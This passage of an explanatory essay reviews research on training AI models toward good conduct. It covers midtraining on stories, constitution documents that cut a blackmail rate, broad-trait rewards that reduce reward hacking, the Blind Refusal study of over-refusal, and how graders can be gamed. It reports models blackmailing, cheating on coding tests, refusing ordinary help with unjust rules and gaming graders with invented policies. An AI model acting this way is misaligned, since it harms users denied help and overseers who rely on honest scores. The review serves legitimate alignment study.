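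OpenAI also had disappointing results with documents. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), its researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 accounts of fictional AI systems that behaved well, including their reasons for not behaving badly. This improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations. In more realistic conversations, it did about as well on most tests as a model trained on accounts of AI systems behaving badly. On tasks for AI agents, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, neither model differed significantly overall from one trained on no such accounts.

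Kutasov and colleagues got better results than OpenAI by combining documents about Claude's constitution with stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on their largest dataset reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This may be partly because their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. The documents' content also differed, so it is hard to say which factor mattered more.

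The most encouraging evidence on gaming comes from rewarding broad traits directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote synthetic conversations about 15 traits, such as truthfulness and caution about risks, in 12 areas of life. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. These conversations made up 5% of the training data for one OpenAI model, while a second model received the same amount of training without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It gamed less on several tests, including one based on *School of Reward Hacks*.

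In a further experiment, the training conversations concerned only health, and the model still gamed less on coding tasks, so it is unlikely that it had merely practiced something close to the test. But these tests measured how readily a finished model games new tasks. The researchers don't report whether the model would keep gaming less through a long training run that used a flawed rubric. The comparison model was trained on ordinary data, not on narrow safety rules, so the result doesn't show that broad traits work better than rules. The training also rewarded answers that displayed the traits without explaining any reasons to the model.

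### Following rules that don't deserve it

If safety training teaches models to follow rules without considering their purpose, they will probably also defer to other people's bad rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. In most of the requests, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed for a justified exception. Others involved fair rules, for comparison. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 18 model configurations across seven model families.

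The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about rules that didn't deserve compliance. This includes answers that offered sympathy, general information or legal alternatives but didn't help the user do what they had asked. Even when these requests didn't call for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, the models declined 59.6% of them. The quality of the rule had some effect, since the models helped with 24.6% of all requests about rules that didn't deserve compliance and only 4.2% of those about fair rules. In more than half of the refusals, according to the grader, the model had considered whether the rule deserved to be followed.

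This last figure fits poorly with the view that models need to understand reasons. Many models could apparently explain what was wrong with a rule but still wouldn't help anyone break it. Similarly, the model that quoted the charter before choosing profit could state the principle but didn't act on it.

*Blind Refusal* provides little evidence about which kind of training causes this behavior, because Pattison and colleagues tested finished models and didn't compare ways of training them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests about bad rules. OpenAI has taught some of its models to recall its safety specifications, but the study doesn't show that this made GPT-5.4 stricter. Claude and Gemini did best at telling good rules from bad ones. Because Gemini comes from a different company, this result is weak evidence that Claude's constitution made the difference. Grok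 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules, but also with 33.5% of those about fair ones, so it was mostly just more permissive.

Some of these refusals may also be what the developers intended. They count as over-refusal only if the written policy says the model should help. A developer might reasonably prefer a model to suggest a formal complaint, because the model can't check whether a landlord is as unfair as the user claims. A model that helps whenever a rule sounds unjust gives people a reason to exaggerate the injustice, which is the constitution's point about rules and manipulation.

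### Someone still has to grade judgment

Reinforcement learning requires a score, whether developers want a model to follow rules or to use judgment. A grader can check whether an answer "recommends professional help" by looking for a recommendation, but checking whether it "gives this person what they need" requires working out what the person needs, and a model can learn to write answers that merely sound attentive.

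Pattison and colleagues provide some evidence that graders are less reliable on such questions. Two people checked GPT-5.4's verdicts on 200 answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the grader scored 0.89 and 0.93 against them on whether an answer helped, deflected or flatly refused, but only 0.59 and 0.51 on whether it had seriously considered the rule's legitimacy. The grader's mistakes were mostly to give credit for consideration that the people didn't see, so the true share of thoughtful refusals is probably lower than reported. If such a grader supplied the reward, a model could probably earn credit with a few sentences about fairness.

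Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training examples using scores from a learned preference reward model than when a grader checked whether the model being trained had resisted the temptation. They think the reward model at the time was badly calibrated about good behavior in such situations.

A simple calculation shows what a broader standard has to achieve. Suppose that recommending professional help is right in 90% of emotional conversations, and that the grader applies this rule correctly 98% of the time. The reward then favors the better answer in

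$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.884$$

or 88.4% of conversations. The second term covers cases where the rule is wrong and a grading mistake happens to cancel the error. A grader that judges what each person needs does better only if it is right more than 88.4% of the time. These numbers are invented, but a strong grader could plausibly reach that level on ordinary answers.

The broader grader would also have to stay that accurate while a model trained against it. The narrow rule fails mainly in the one conversation in ten where a referral is wrong, and developers can look for those cases and write an exception. The broader grader's mistakes depend more on how an answer is worded, which a model can change, much as Liu and colleagues' chat model did by inventing policies.

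Developers can teach broad values while grading with specific criteria, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did. In one of their examples, a user wants to update the software on hundreds of warehouse robots before an important visit, just to make the robots' lights brighter. One criterion requires the answer to "State the residual risk plainly."

The printed answer, shortened for space, recommends avoiding a full update and gives sensible precautions. It ends with a note that the residual risk "remains nonzero". That note probably satisfies the criterion, but it would be true of almost any plan.
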